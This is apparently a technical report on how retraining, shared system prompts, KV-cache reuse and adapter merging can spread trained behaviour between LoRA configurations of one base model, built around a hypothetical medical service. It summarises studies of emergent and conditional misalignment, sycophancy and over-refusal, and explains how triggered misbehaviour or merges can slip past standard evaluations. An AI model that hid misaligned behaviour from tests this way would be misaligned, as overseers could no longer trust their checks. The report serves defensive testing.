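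These results give good reason to doubt quick cures and internal warning signs, but less reason to doubt the spread itself, which Rao and colleagues reproduced at both rank 1 and rank 32. The blunt adviser's new answers are meant to be shorter than its old ones, so if its behaviour changes on other subjects, the cause could be the length of the training examples rather than the advice in them.

### Choices when retraining the blunt adviser

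Unlike the training examples in the experiments, the company's are supposed to be good advice. Wang and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer led to broad misalignment, slightly more so for the subtle ones, but training on correct answers did not. A careful set of answers about colds is therefore unlikely to make the blunt adviser malicious. It could still make the adviser too relaxed about chest pain, and the standard questions would not detect that.

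The danger grows if some examples are wrong, for instance because a writer dismissed a symptom that needed a doctor. In the OpenAI experiments, according to Drake and Eberstadt, misalignment appeared once about a quarter of the health answers were incorrect, while for code the share was about three quarters. A company can look for its own threshold with the design in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which starts with correct answers to 6,000 medical questions and replaces a growing share of them with subtly harmful answers to the same questions. Having doctors review the examples is probably a better use of money than tuning the adapter's rank.

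The rank is worth testing at two or three values, since the same rank behaved differently on different models. Changing the rank also changes the multiplier α/r unless α is scaled with it, so the company should compare adapters that have learned the new referral rule equally well. Otherwise, a change may spread less only because the adapter learned the rule less well.

There is little evidence that training fewer layers contains a change. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B may have barely changed because LoRA reached the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers. But LoRA also reached the feed-forward matrices in all 64, and a single rank-1 adapter was enough to misalign other models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three separately trained adapters for one small Qwen model shared three of their five most important attention heads.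 Those heads are reasonable places to look for the effect, but nobody seems to have shown that leaving them untrained prevents it. The overlap also means that two configurations can develop the same fault without any leakage between them.

There is better support for varying the data, which the company can do by mixing in questions about drug interactions, suicide, tax and family quarrels, each with the blunt adviser's existing answer. If the core examples are bad, this may only hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on a mixture of harmful and harmless data can pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembles the harmful data. Adding a code template to an ordinary question was enough to get such answers from GPT-4o trained partly on insecure code. The equivalent for the blunt adviser would be a question about money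 that comes up halfway through a conversation about a sore throat.

When training stops also affects how far a change spreads. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment generally grew as the training loss fell, and that changing the learning-rate schedule didn't narrow the effect at the same loss. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints every few steps and found that, on average, the last one without significant misalignment had learned 93 per cent of the coding task. These findings are compatible because loss can keep falling after a model has mastered a task. Stopping early worked less well for medical training, where it avoided the spread to untruthful answers in 67 per cent of cases. The company should save checkpoints and use the earliest one that meets its referral target.

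A test of the spread needs questions that the training set doesn't cover, and medical questions alone are a poor choice. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained LoRA adapters on each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. After training on medical advice, asking for financial advice is therefore a more sensitive test than asking for a summary of a medical article. The test should also include many questions. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on wrong career advice gave misaligned answers at very different rates across 44 questions, most often on those about safety and harm.

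A single overall score can also miss differences in specific behaviours. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original eight questions. In 68 per cent of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of eight behaviours, most often deception. For the blunt adviser, the company should keep separate scores for missed emergencies, drug interactions, suicide, honesty and advice outside medicine, and compare each with the score before retraining. It should also train a control adapter on the same questions, with answers that follow the old referral rule but are cut to the length of the new answers. If the control's scores change in the same way, the new rule is not the cause.

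## Sharing a system prompt, as text and as cached computation

The company can often change what a configuration favours by adding a sentence to the system prompt, which is faster than retraining and has a similar result. If both advisers start from the same prompt, the sentence affects both. They may also share the computation done on that prompt, which is less visible, because servers store it and reuse it for later requests.

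### One edit, two adapters

Suppose the company adds "Mention a doctor only if the symptoms could be serious" to the common prompt, intending it for the blunt adviser. Any effect on the cautious adviser is then leakage, even though no adapter has changed.

The effect will usually differ between the two. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, explain why with a formula, which they use to study how typing errors and paraphrases upset LoRA-tuned summarisers. If an edit changes a layer's input from x to x + ε, the layer's output changes by

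W₀ε + BAε

The first term is the same for every configuration, and the second depends on the adapter. In the one-layer example from earlier, the input was (1, 2). If the edit adds ε = (0, 1), both configurations change by (0, 1) through the base matrix. Adapter 1 also copies the second coordinate into the first, so configuration 1 changes by (1, 1) in total. Adapter 2 uses only the first coordinate, which the edit didn't change, so configuration 2 changes by (0, 1) in total. In a real model, this split holds only in the first layer, because by the second layer each adapter has already altered both the input and the change.

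In *Alignment Inertia*, a study from eBay, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) measured how far a written policy changes a model's decisions. They first asked two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to decide without a policy whether to remove or allow 500 health claims and 500 posts from a hate-speech dataset. Then they put a permissive or a restrictive policy in the system prompt and counted how many removals became approvals under the permissive policy, and how many approvals became removals under the restrictive one.

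The policies don't require every such switch, since true health claims should stay up under both. The clearest results are for claims labelled a mixture of true and false, which the permissive policy allows and the restrictive one removes. The permissive prompt reversed 85 per cent of Llama's removals of such claims, but the restrictive prompt reversed only 16 per cent of its approvals. The figures for Mistral were 87 and 64 per cent. An operator therefore can't assume that a sentence meant to make a model more cautious will have as much effect as one meant to make it less cautious, or that it will work equally well on two models.

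In a second experiment, Barreto and colleagues trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on up to 1,500 examples labelled according to each policy. With the restrictive hate-speech policy, the share of approvals that became removals fell from 48 per cent with the prompt alone to 21 per cent with fine-tuning for Llama, and from 58 to 12 per cent for Mistral. They conclude that fine-tuning can increase a model's resistance to an operator's policy.

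The training labels may be a simpler explanation. By the paper's percentages, 99 of the 127 posts in the Llama comparison were neither hateful nor offensive, and the training examples labelled such posts "allow". The adapter allowed 94 of the 99, as it was trained to do. Llama prompted with the written policy, which included an instruction to remove posts "when in doubt", removed 37 of the 99. On the 24 offensive posts, where the labels and the policy agree, the adapter removed 19 and the prompted model removed 21.

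So the experiment is weak evidence of resistance, but it shows that a policy written as a sentence and the same policy taught through examples can set different boundaries. The blunt and cautious adapters learned different referral rules from examples, and a new sentence in the shared prompt has to compete with both. The paper doesn't state whether the tuned models also received the written policy, and it didn't test one prompt edit on several adapters of the same base model. The company will have to do that itself by running both advisers on the same questions before and after the edit.

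### Traits tied to the training prompt

A prompt edit can also have a large effect on one configuration because of how its adapter was trained. What an adapter learns may depend on the prompt that came with its training examples. For example, Drake and Eberstadt's security-exercise prompts kept insecure code from causing misalignment. Inoculation prompting uses this effect deliberately. The trainer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for an unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Because the instruction already accounts for the trait, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it as normal behaviour.

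The trait may still appear when the prompt resembles the one used in training, as the earlier example of a code template added to ordinary questions suggests. Suppose the company trained the blunt adapter with the note "The user has already seen a doctor", so that the adapter would learn to be dismissive only in that case. A year later a colleague who doesn't know this adds "Many of our users have already seen a doctor" to the common prompt. The blunt adviser could become dismissive with everyone, while the cautious adviser, which never saw the note in training, hardly changes. (Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from apparently unrelated data, can depend on the prompt as well.)

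The software's chat template adds fixed markers to every prompt to show where the system prompt ends, where the user's turn begins and where the answer should start. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, propose that these markers carry a trained behaviour to unrelated questions. Because the markers appear in every training example and every later conversation, they would work like the coordinate shared by all requests for advice in the earlier arithmetic example.

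To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues developed a training method that keeps the model's internal record of the template markers close to the base model's. Their project page, *The Piggyback Hypothesis*, compares it with ordinary fine-tuning on three narrow behaviours:

| Trained behaviour | Unwanted use on other topics, ordinary training | Same, with the markers held close to the base |
|---|---|---|
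| Declining to answer legal questions | 68% | 20% |
| Calling a medical search tool for health questions | 52% | 29% |
| Refusing financial questions | 91% | 47% |

The models learned the intended behaviour equally well either way, at 96 to 100 per cent. The markers therefore explain much of the spread, but not all of it, since in the last case the models still refused almost half the questions on other topics. The method would be worth trying on the blunt adapter, whose new referral rule is meant to apply only to minor complaints.

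A later paper from the same group, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), examined which parts of the prompt matter by copying a base model's activations at single layers into tuned models. According to the summary in *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026), behaviours that had stayed narrow depended on the system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn, while behaviours that had spread widely depended on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If this holds for other models, editing the system prompt is more likely to disturb a narrow rule, such as the one about referrals, than a broad change of character.

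The common part of the prompt is safer if it contains only facts, such as emergency numbers and opening hours, and each configuration's value instructions go in a separate part. The company should also treat any edit to the common part as a new release of every configuration, and test each one. Storing each adapter's training prompts with the adapter would help whoever edits the system prompt check for wording the adapter was trained on.

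### What the KV cache stores

Even if the shared prompt never changes, the computation done on it can still connect configurations. In each attention layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. ("Value" here is unrelated to moral values.) To process the current token, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the value vectors. Later tokens never change the key or value vector of an earlier one, so the server can compute these vectors once and store them as the KV cache.

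A model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the prompt and caches a key and a value vector for every token at every layer. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time and adds to the cache at each step. Prefix caching reuses cached entries across requests, so if a thousand conversations begin with the same system prompt, the server can process that prompt once and start every conversation from the stored entries.

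The cached keys and values depend on the model's weights as well as the prompt's text. An adapter on the key matrix changes the keys directly. An adapter that doesn't modify the key or value matrices still changes the cache from the second layer on, because it changes the first layer's output, from which the second layer computes its keys and values.

Suppose the matrix in the one-layer example produces keys, and the prompt consists of two tokens, (1, 2) and (2, 1). Adapter 1 gives them the keys (3, 2) and (3, 1), and adapter 2 gives them (1, 3) and (2, 3). Configuration 2 processes a new token with the query (1, 0). If we leave out a scaling constant, its own keys give scores of 1 and 2, which become attention weights of 27 and 73 per cent. With configuration 1's cached keys, both scores are 3 and the attention weights are equal. If retraining doubles B₁, configuration 1's keys become (5,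 2) and (4, 1), and the attention weights become 73 and 27 per cent. Retraining adapter 1 has therefore changed configuration 2, even though configuration 2's own parameters and prompt text are the same.

### How much behaviour moves with the cache

Loos and Eberle measured how much of a trained behaviour the cache carries. They trained adapters for 12 tasks on each of three open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, using rank 32 on all linear layers. Four tasks taught conventions: answering in German, writing in lower case, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when told to give only the answer. Four taught dispositions. Three of these used the bad medical, financial and sports advice known to cause emergent misalignment. The fourth taught sycophancy, using conversations in which the assistant agreed with a user's claims about geography, whether true or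 false. Loos and Eberle then tested how often the model endorsed false claims on other subjects. The other four tasks taught abilities, such as converting shipping records to a house format or writing Georgian words in phonetic symbols.

They then had the base model write answers using a cache from the tuned model, and vice versa. The cache covered every prompt token except the last, the whole prompt, or both the prompt and the answer. Covering the answer requires running both models side by side, because the model supplying the cache must also process each new answer token. Each rate they report comes from 860 to 3,000 answers.

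| Type of task | Base model using the tuned model's cache | Tuned model using the base model's cache |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions | Mostly shows the trained behaviour | Mostly loses it |
| Dispositions | Shows much of it, if the cache includes the last prompt token | Mostly loses it, though sycophancy needs a larger share of the cache |
| Abilities | Mostly lacks them, apart from some phonetic transcription | Mostly keeps them |

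Llama was an exception, as it kept reasoning step by step whichever cache it used. The base Qwen2.5 was another, writing in lower case only about 48 per cent of the time. When tuned models had to parse sentences using the base model's cache entries for both prompt and answer, 17 to 41 per cent of their outputs fell into repetitive loops. Elsewhere the answers stayed coherent, so damaged text alone does not explain the lost behaviours.

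The most worrying result comes from Qwen2.5 tuned on bad medical advice. The base model gave no misaligned answers with its own cache, while 7.2 per cent of the tuned model's answers were misaligned. When the base model used the tuned model's cache, 4.8 per cent of its answers were misaligned, about two thirds of the tuned model's rate, even though the base model's weights had not changed.

An ordinary server mistake wouldn't reproduce the 4.8 per cent result, which required the tuned model to process the answer as well as the prompt. A prefix cache normally supplies only earlier prompt tokens, and the server has to process at least the last prompt token afresh to predict the first word of the answer. When the tuned cache left out that last token, it wasn't enough to misalign the base version of either Qwen model, though conventions usually still transferred. If a server gave the cautious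 adviser the blunt adviser's cache by mistake, the adviser's warnings would probably get shorter before its judgement got worse.

Loos and Eberle also transferred the cache one token at a time and measured how close the next-word probabilities came to those of each model. Most of the shift happened at a few positions. On Qwen2.5, several behaviours had moved a long way towards the tuned model by the end of the system prompt. The user's question added little, but the markers just before the answer moved them further, especially the dispositions. On Qwen3.5, which had no system prompt in these tests, nearly all the shift in conventions and dispositions came at those markers.

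The important positions held text that was identical in all the training examples, and Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning stores a behaviour in the few positions like these. In a service with a common system prompt, many requests share those positions, so a prefix cache is especially likely to hold them. How much of the behaviour a faulty cache would transfer depends on the model. The stored system prompt could matter a good deal on Qwen2.5, but on Qwen3.5 the stored text would have to include the final markers, which come after the user's question. A change in probabilities also doesn't always change the finished answer.

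The learning rate made a difference only when the tuned model used the base model's cache. For German on Qwen2.5, the tuned model stopped answering in German with that cache at the experiments' standard LoRA learning rate of 10⁻⁵, but still answered in German 86 per cent of the time at a rate 20 times higher. Barreto and colleagues trained at that higher rate, so it is not an unusual setting. In the other direction, the tuned model's cache made 78 to 97 per cent of the base model's answers German at every LoRA learning rate tested. An adapter trained at a high learning rate may therefore keep much of its trained behaviour when it uses another model's cache, but its own cache can still change another model's behaviour.

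The experiments always paired a tuned model with its base, whereas a mix-up in the medical service would pair two adapters. The cautious adapter might partly correct for the blunt adapter's cache, or the two might combine in a less predictable way. All three models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Until someone tests pairs of adapters, the company should assume that one adapter's cache can change how the other adviser behaves.

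### Adapter IDs in the cache key

Serving software prevents mix-ups by labelling what it stores. *Automatic Prefix Caching*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source server vLLM, describes one way to do this. vLLM divides the cache into blocks of a fixed number of tokens and identifies each full block by a hash of its tokens, the previous block's hash, and extra items such as the LoRA adapter's ID. A new request can reuse a block only if all of these match.

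If the blunt adviser has processed the common prompt with adapter ID 2, a request to the cautious adviser with ID 1 produces different hashes for the same words. Nothing in the cache matches, so the server processes the prompt again. This takes some extra time but prevents one adviser from reusing computation done with the other's adapter.

This protection works only if each adapter has its own ID. According to vLLM's reference page for adapter requests, each adapter must have a globally unique number, but this is "currently not enforced in vLLM." If a deployment script gives both adapters the number 1, their blocks get the same hashes, and whichever adviser runs first leaves entries that the other can reuse. Comparing the hashes of the adapter files won't reveal this, because the files are intact. Servers that number their adapters independently could cause the same problem if they share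 a block store.

A second risk comes from an option that replaces a loaded adapter with a new one under the same number. The option's documentation doesn't mention clearing the blocks that the old adapter wrote. If they remain, the retrained blunt adviser would start from its predecessor's processing of the system prompt. This involves two versions of one configuration, so it isn't strictly leakage, but it could make the retraining look less effective than it was, or hide a fault until the server discards the old blocks. The company can avoid both risks by giving every version of every adapter a new number. It should also give each version a new name, because vLLM treats two adapter requests with the same name as equal.

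Other caching software may label its entries less precisely. QuillCache's *Identity-safe reuse*, a page from a small caching project, claims that three established systems, Mooncake, LMCache and KVBM, look up blocks by their tokens alone and could therefore serve one adapter's entries to another. The project is promoting its own stricter cache, and the page includes no test of the claim. An operator who uses a separate cache store should read its documentation or test it before assuming that it does or doesn't keep adapters' entries separate.

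vLLM already offers an additional safeguard, a "cache salt", which is an arbitrary string that it adds to the hash of the first block. Each later hash includes the one before it, so the salt changes every hash in the chain. Its stated purpose is privacy, since an attacker can sometimes tell from the response time whether a prompt is already cached. But if the company gives each configuration its own salt, such as "cautious, version 7", the two advisers' blocks will stay separate even if their adapter numbers clash. This doesn't prevent any useful sharing between configurations with ordinary adapters, because they can't validly share blocks anyway.

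A simple test is to empty the cache, send a long prompt to the blunt adviser, and then send the same prompt to the cautious one. The second request should get no cache hits. If it gets any, the company should compare the cautious adviser's logits with those it produces with an empty cache, allowing for small rounding differences from batch size.

Some systems also reuse passages from the middle of a prompt, such as a drug leaflet that appears in many conversations. The text that came before the passage when it was cached then matters, even if the weights are the same. *KV-Repurpose* (2026), a testbed for this kind of reuse, put a family name before a passage, kept only the passage's cache, and reused it in a new prompt. The model occasionally reproduced the name, although neither the passage nor the new prompt contained it. A leaflet first processed after the blunt adviser's instructions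 could likewise carry traces of those instructions to the cautious adviser. vLLM's chained hashes prevent this because a block matches only when everything before it matches too. A system that drops the chain to reuse more should process each passage with nothing private or specific to one configuration before it.

### Sharing caches on purpose

Processing the same long conversation once for each adapter takes a lot of computation, so several research groups have designed ways to share the cache. Whether this preserves isolation depends on which weights produced the cache entries. If configuration j reads a cache that the base model wrote, retraining adapter i can't affect j's answers, because they depend only on W₀ and j's own adapter. But if the cache was written with adapter i, Aᵢ and Bᵢ enter j's calculation, so retraining adapter i can change j's answers.

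Activated LoRA shares only the cache entries that the base model would have produced. The adapter stays off until a chosen sequence of tokens appears, and from then on it changes the query, key and value vectors. The base model and any number of activated adapters can therefore share all the entries before that point. Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, built this into vLLM. Their version leaves the adapter's ID out of the hash for blocks before the activation point and includes it afterwards.

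In tests, the base model wrote a text and an adapter then evaluated it in 16 tokens. With prompts of 65,000 tokens, activated adapters finished the evaluation up to 58 times faster than ordinary ones and produced their first token more than 100 times faster. Long prompts and short answers favour the method, so a medical conversation with a short prompt and a long answer would gain much less.

Li and colleagues used randomly generated adapters and prompts, which is reasonable for measuring speed but provides no evidence about behaviour. They note that activated adapters need a higher rank than ordinary ones for the same task (they used 32 instead of 8), and that earlier work found slightly lower accuracy on more complex tasks, such as those that require longer answers, as medical advice does. Loos and Eberle's results are another reason for caution. The ordinary adapters in their study encoded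 conventions and dispositions largely by changing how the model processed the prompt, and an activated adapter is switched off during that stage. Training an activated adapter from the start may solve this, particularly if it switches on before the markers at the end of the prompt. The company would need to test whether an adapter trained this way learns the cautious adviser's values as well as an ordinary one does.

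*ICaRus* (Woo, Kil and colleagues, 2026) goes further by keeping the cache independent of the adapters for the answer as well as the prompt. It treats the model as two parts, one that writes the cache and one that reads it to predict the next token, and trains only the second. Every variant therefore produces an identical cache for the same text. With eight variants working together, the slowest responses came up to 11 times sooner than in a conventional system, and the server handled up to 3.8 times as much work. The design preserves isolation because retraining one variant can't alter the cache another reads. Its published comparisons cover task accuracy, and nobody seems to have tested whether a variant trained this way can hold a distinct set of values.

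*DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes the riskier approach of letting one fine-tuned variant use another's cache. According to Loos and Eberle, its central finding is that reusing the whole cache lowers accuracy but recomputing a few layers restores it. Restoring accuracy is not enough for the medical service, because the layers that the system doesn't recompute still hold the other variant's entries, so any retraining of the blunt adviser can change the cautious one. In Loos and Eberle's experiments, abilities survived the wrong cache fairly well but conventions and dispositions did not, so an accuracy benchmark is the kind of test most likely to miss the damage. Direct reuse can change even factual answers, as *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) found when it moved caches between five pairs of closely related models.

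An ordinary adapter can reuse the base model's cache entries without special training. Loos and Eberle cite an experiment by Dushyant Rajput in which ordinary adapters for question answering and mathematics lost only a few points this way. Reusing the entries can weaken the values that each adapter was trained to have, though it doesn't cause leakage between adapters. It would also remove some bad behaviour. In the tests on Qwen2.5 and Llama, adapters trained on bad medical advice gave no misaligned answers when they used the base model's cache for the prompt.

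Sharing a cache can also remove the effects of safety training. *To Cache or Not to Cache* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) studied models that had received instruction and safety training but read a cache computed by the pretrained model, which had not. According to Loos and Eberle, most of the models became more harmful, and the reused value vectors mattered more than the reused keys. The medical service's shared base may already have some safety training, which would reduce the loss, but anything the cautious adapter adds could still be lost. If the company wants the saving from a shared cache, it should compare the cautious adviser's refusals, warnings and referrals with the cache on and off, using the adapter it actually serves.

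## Merging adapters

So far the server has kept the adapters separate from the base and applied one at a time. Engineers often merge them instead, by doing arithmetic on the weights. They may merge an adapter into a private copy of the base, merge it into the base that all configurations share, or combine several adapters into a new one. These operations affect the cautious adviser very differently.

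### Folding an adapter into the base

Folding replaces W₀ with W₀ + BA, so the server no longer needs a separate adapter file. The folded model computes the same function because (W₀ + BA)x equals W₀x + BAx. If the company folds the blunt adapter into a private copy of the base, the cautious adviser doesn't change. The two advisers then share no weights, which protects the cautious one even better, but the blunt adviser takes up as much storage as a whole model.

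The results match only up to rounding. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. The next number above 1 in this format is about 1.008. If a base weight is 1 and the adapter adds 0.003, the computer rounds the sum to 1 and loses the correction that a separate adapter would have kept. These errors are tiny and go in both directions, but the company should still compare the folded copy's logits with those of the original pair before deploying it.

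Merging an adapter into the shared base is riskier. A server can merge the adapter it needs now and subtract it when a request for another configuration arrives, as Hu and colleagues suggested for switching between tasks. Subtraction restores W₀ in exact arithmetic, but it may not in bfloat16. In the example above, the server has already rounded the merged weight to 1, so subtracting 0.003 gives 0.997, which rounds to about 0.996. Every configuration then uses a base weight of about 0.996 instead of 1.

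Subtracting the wrong version of an adapter would do far more damage. Suppose the server merges the blunt adapter into the base, the company retrains that adapter, and the server then subtracts the new version instead of the old one. In the one-layer example, where retraining doubles B₁, the base becomes W₀ + B₁A₁ − 2B₁A₁ = W₀ − B₁A₁. Configuration 2 then outputs (−1, 3) instead of (1, 3), although its own adapter is intact. If the server subtracts nothing, configuration 2 outputs (3, 3).

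The company can avoid both faults by reloading a clean copy of the base instead of subtracting the adapter. If that takes too long, it should at least check the base after each switch by hashing the weights in the server's memory, not the file on disk.

### Combining adapters

Suppose the company wants a third adviser, somewhere between the cautious and the blunt one, without writing new training examples. It can add the two adapters' updates and save the sum as a new adapter. The original files don't change, so both existing advisers keep their guarantee. The third adviser doesn't have that guarantee, because it is built from both adapters. If the company retrains the blunt adapter and then rebuilds the merge, the third adviser changes too.

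In the one-layer example, adapter 1 adds (2, 0) to the input and adapter 2 adds (0, 1). The sum of their products, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, therefore adds (2, 1). An engineer might instead add the factors, since these are what the adapter files contain, and multiply afterwards:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two products are cross terms. Each pairs one adapter's column with the other adapter's row, a combination that neither adapter learned. In the example, B₁ + B₂ and A₁ + A₂ are both (1, 1), so the merged adapter adds (3, 3), of which (1, 2) comes from the cross terms.

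The cross terms also depend on how the file represents the adapter, so two adapter files that behave identically can produce different merges. Changing the sign of both B₁ and A₁ leaves their product the same, so configuration 1 behaves exactly as before. But both cross terms change sign, and the merged adapter adds (1, −1) instead of (3, 3). Applying a merge weight of one half to both of an adapter's factors also cuts its own contribution to a quarter instead of a half.

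Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *LoRI*, call this linear merging and compare it with concatenated merging, which places B₁ and B₂ side by side in one wide matrix and stacks A₁ on top of A₂. Multiplying the two larger matrices gives B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, with no cross terms. The merged adapter has a higher rank, so two adapters of rank 16 make one of rank 32. When they merged four ordinary LoRA adapters, one of them trained for safety, the concatenated version refused 84.4 per cent of harmful requests and the linear version 79.4 per cent. Other researchers use "linear" for adding the products, so readers can't tell from the name alone whether a merge contains cross terms.

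Adding several updates at full strength can change the model too much, which is why many merge rules first shrink the updates or remove some of their entries. Task arithmetic multiplies each update by a constant, such as 0.5. TIES sets the smallest entries of each update to zero, chooses a sign for each position, and combines only the entries with that sign. If two adapters have 0.6 and −0.2 at the same position, plain addition gives 0.4, while TIES drops the −0.2 and keeps the 0.6. DARE sets a random share of the entries to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it drops half of them, 0.6 becomes either 0 or 1.2, which is still 0.6 on average. Engineers can apply these rules to the product of each adapter's two factors or, as Zhang and colleagues did, to the factors themselves, and the results will generally differ.

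### Which behaviours survive

An equal merge of the two advisers won't necessarily be halfway between them. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied what happens to behaviour that training produced without aiming at it. Their main examples were published adapters with emergent misalignment. For each of two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, they used one adapter trained on bad medical advice and one trained on risky financial advice. They combined two adapters as

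(1 − λ)ΔW₁ + λΔW₂

where ΔW is an adapter's whole update and λ is the mixing weight. Then they asked the merged models general questions that had nothing to do with medicine or finance.

An equal mix of the two misaligned adapters kept 95 per cent of their broad misalignment on Qwen and 92 per cent on Llama, where 100 per cent means that the merged model gave misaligned answers at the average of the two original rates. The figure stayed at or above 83 per cent for every mixing weight from 0.1 to 0.6. When Zhou and Rodolà mixed a misaligned adapter equally with a harmless one, only about 1 per cent of its broad misalignment remained.

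The partner may matter so much because averaging two adapters preserves what they share. Suppose the medical adapter adds (2, 1, 0) to some activation and the financial adapter adds (2, 0, 1), where the first number stands for general malice and the others for the two subjects. Their average is (2, 0.5, 0.5), which keeps all of the malice but only half of each subject. If the partner adds nothing along these directions, the average is (1, 0.5, 0), so the malice is halved too. The measured misalignment fell by 99 per cent rather than by half, so misalignment must fall much faster than the strength of the malice.

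The broad misalignment also faded faster than the narrow harm that the adapters had learned in training. With a weight of 0.4 on the harmless adapter, the Qwen adapter trained on bad medical advice kept 10 per cent of its misalignment on general questions but 37 per cent on medical ones. Zhou and Rodolà tested 28 combinations of adapter and mixing weight. The narrow harm persisted significantly more in 22 of them, and the reverse never happened. Merging with two other harmless adapters, trained for mathematics and retrieval, gave the same pattern on Llama.

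If the company merged a suspect medical adapter with harmless ones and asked only the standard general questions, it might therefore find nothing wrong even though the model still gave bad answers about medicine. The study's medical questions were the general ones set in a hospital, such as how a doctor might make a quick buck, so they don't measure how fast clinical errors like missed emergencies fade. The company would have to test for those separately.

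The misalignment may fade mostly because merging weakens the misaligned adapter, whatever the harmless adapter contains. Zhou and Rodolà also tested the misaligned adapters without merging them, by deleting random entries. Deleting a quarter of the entries left 48 per cent of the broad misalignment on Qwen, close to the 51 per cent that remained when the harmless adapter had a quarter of the weight. Deleting half left 1 per cent, the same as an equal mix. But deleting the smallest three quarters left 74 per cent, because the large entries produce most of the misalignment. If lost strength explains the fading, someone who later raises the merged adapter's scaling could bring the misalignment back. The experiments don't settle this, but an operator can check by running the merged adapter at twice its normal scaling.

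The mixing weight is also a poor measure of how much of an adapter's effect remains after merging. In the main tests, Zhou and Rodolà scaled each harmless partner to the size of the misaligned adapter. Without that scaling, the retrieval adapter removed both the broad and the narrow misalignment at a weight of only 0.1.

Some behaviour appears only when a model trains on two kinds of examples together, and merging can't recreate it. Zhou and Rodolà's other test used activation oracles, which are adapters that read another model's internal activations and answer questions about them. The oracles had to recover a secret word that the other model was hiding. An oracle trained on two tasks together found the word 23.7 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on only one of the tasks found it at most 9.5 per cent of the time, and merges of the two found it between 6.2 and 12.6 per cent of the time.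 The best weighted sum of the separate updates reproduced only 37 per cent of the jointly trained update, measured by squared size. A third medical adviser made by merging a blunt adapter with a cautious one might have the same problem, because learning when to use each manner may require examples of both in the same training run.

### Losses in ability and refusals

Merging can also weaken abilities the model already had. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) combined four public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine. Adding all four at full strength lowered the model's score from 0.707 to 0.603 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 0.628 to 0.445 on HumanEval, a programming test.

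Some of the loss comes from the individual adapters rather than from interference between them. On its own, the mathematics adapter lowered the model's GSM8K score by 4.7 percentage points and the general language adapter lowered it by 5.3, while the medical adapter raised it by 1.6, which may be noise. These changes add up to a loss of 8.4 points, compared with about 10 for the merge. Separate effects on a test score don't necessarily add up, but these leave little for interference to explain. The merge's 18-point loss on HumanEval is harder to account for, because the study tested only the code adapter individually on that benchmark, and it lowered the score by just 3 points.

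A faulty adapter can also be mistaken for interference. One adapter listed for Llama-3.1 had been trained on the older Llama-3, and including it roughly doubled the loss on GSM8K. Another adapter's update was too small to have any effect. Aharon and colleagues therefore check that an adapter's declared base model is the right one and that its total update exceeds a minimum size. Only 7.5 per cent of 80 randomly chosen public adapters passed. A company that merges only adapters it trained itself avoids most of these problems, but it should still test each one alone before merging.

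Weaker merges did much better on GSM8K. Halving each update before adding them brought the score back to 0.705, and TIES reached 0.712. But according to the study, none of the four adapters clearly improved GSM8K by itself, so a rule could do well on this test by weakening them all. Zhou and Rodolà's results support this suspicion. When they mixed a harmless adapter into the misaligned Qwen adapter with a weight of 0.1, linear merging kept 85 per cent of the broad misalignment and TIES kept 48 per cent. The values that distinguish the two medical advisers exist only in their adapters, so a merge rule that protects the base model's abilities may do so by erasing those values, and it would still score well on a mathematics test.

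Zhang and colleagues' experiments included safety behaviour, which is closer to a value change. They merged adapters for language understanding, mathematics, code and safety on Llama-3-8B, with equal weights. The safety adapter's training data included 2,000 safety instructions. The table gives percentages for three of the skills before and after merging. "LoRI" is a kind of adapter they developed.

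| Adapters | Mathematics | Code (any of ten attempts) | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA, each alone | 64.4 | 50.8 | 91.6 |
| Concatenated | 57.8 | 22.3 | 84.4 |
| Linear | 54.1 | 23.3 | 79.4 |
| Smallest entries removed | 50.3 | 42.4 | 74.4 |
| TIES | 24.0 | 51.7 | 77.8 |
| DARE | 48.9 | 53.5 | 74.1 |
| LoRI, each alone | 63.2 | 63.2 | 92.8 |
| LoRI, concatenated | 55.8 | 62.2 | 86.6 |

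Every merging rule reduced refusals. Some loss was to be expected, since three of the four adapters had no safety training, and a rule that worked well for code often did badly elsewhere. DARE, which an operator might choose for its code score, had the lowest refusal rate in the table.

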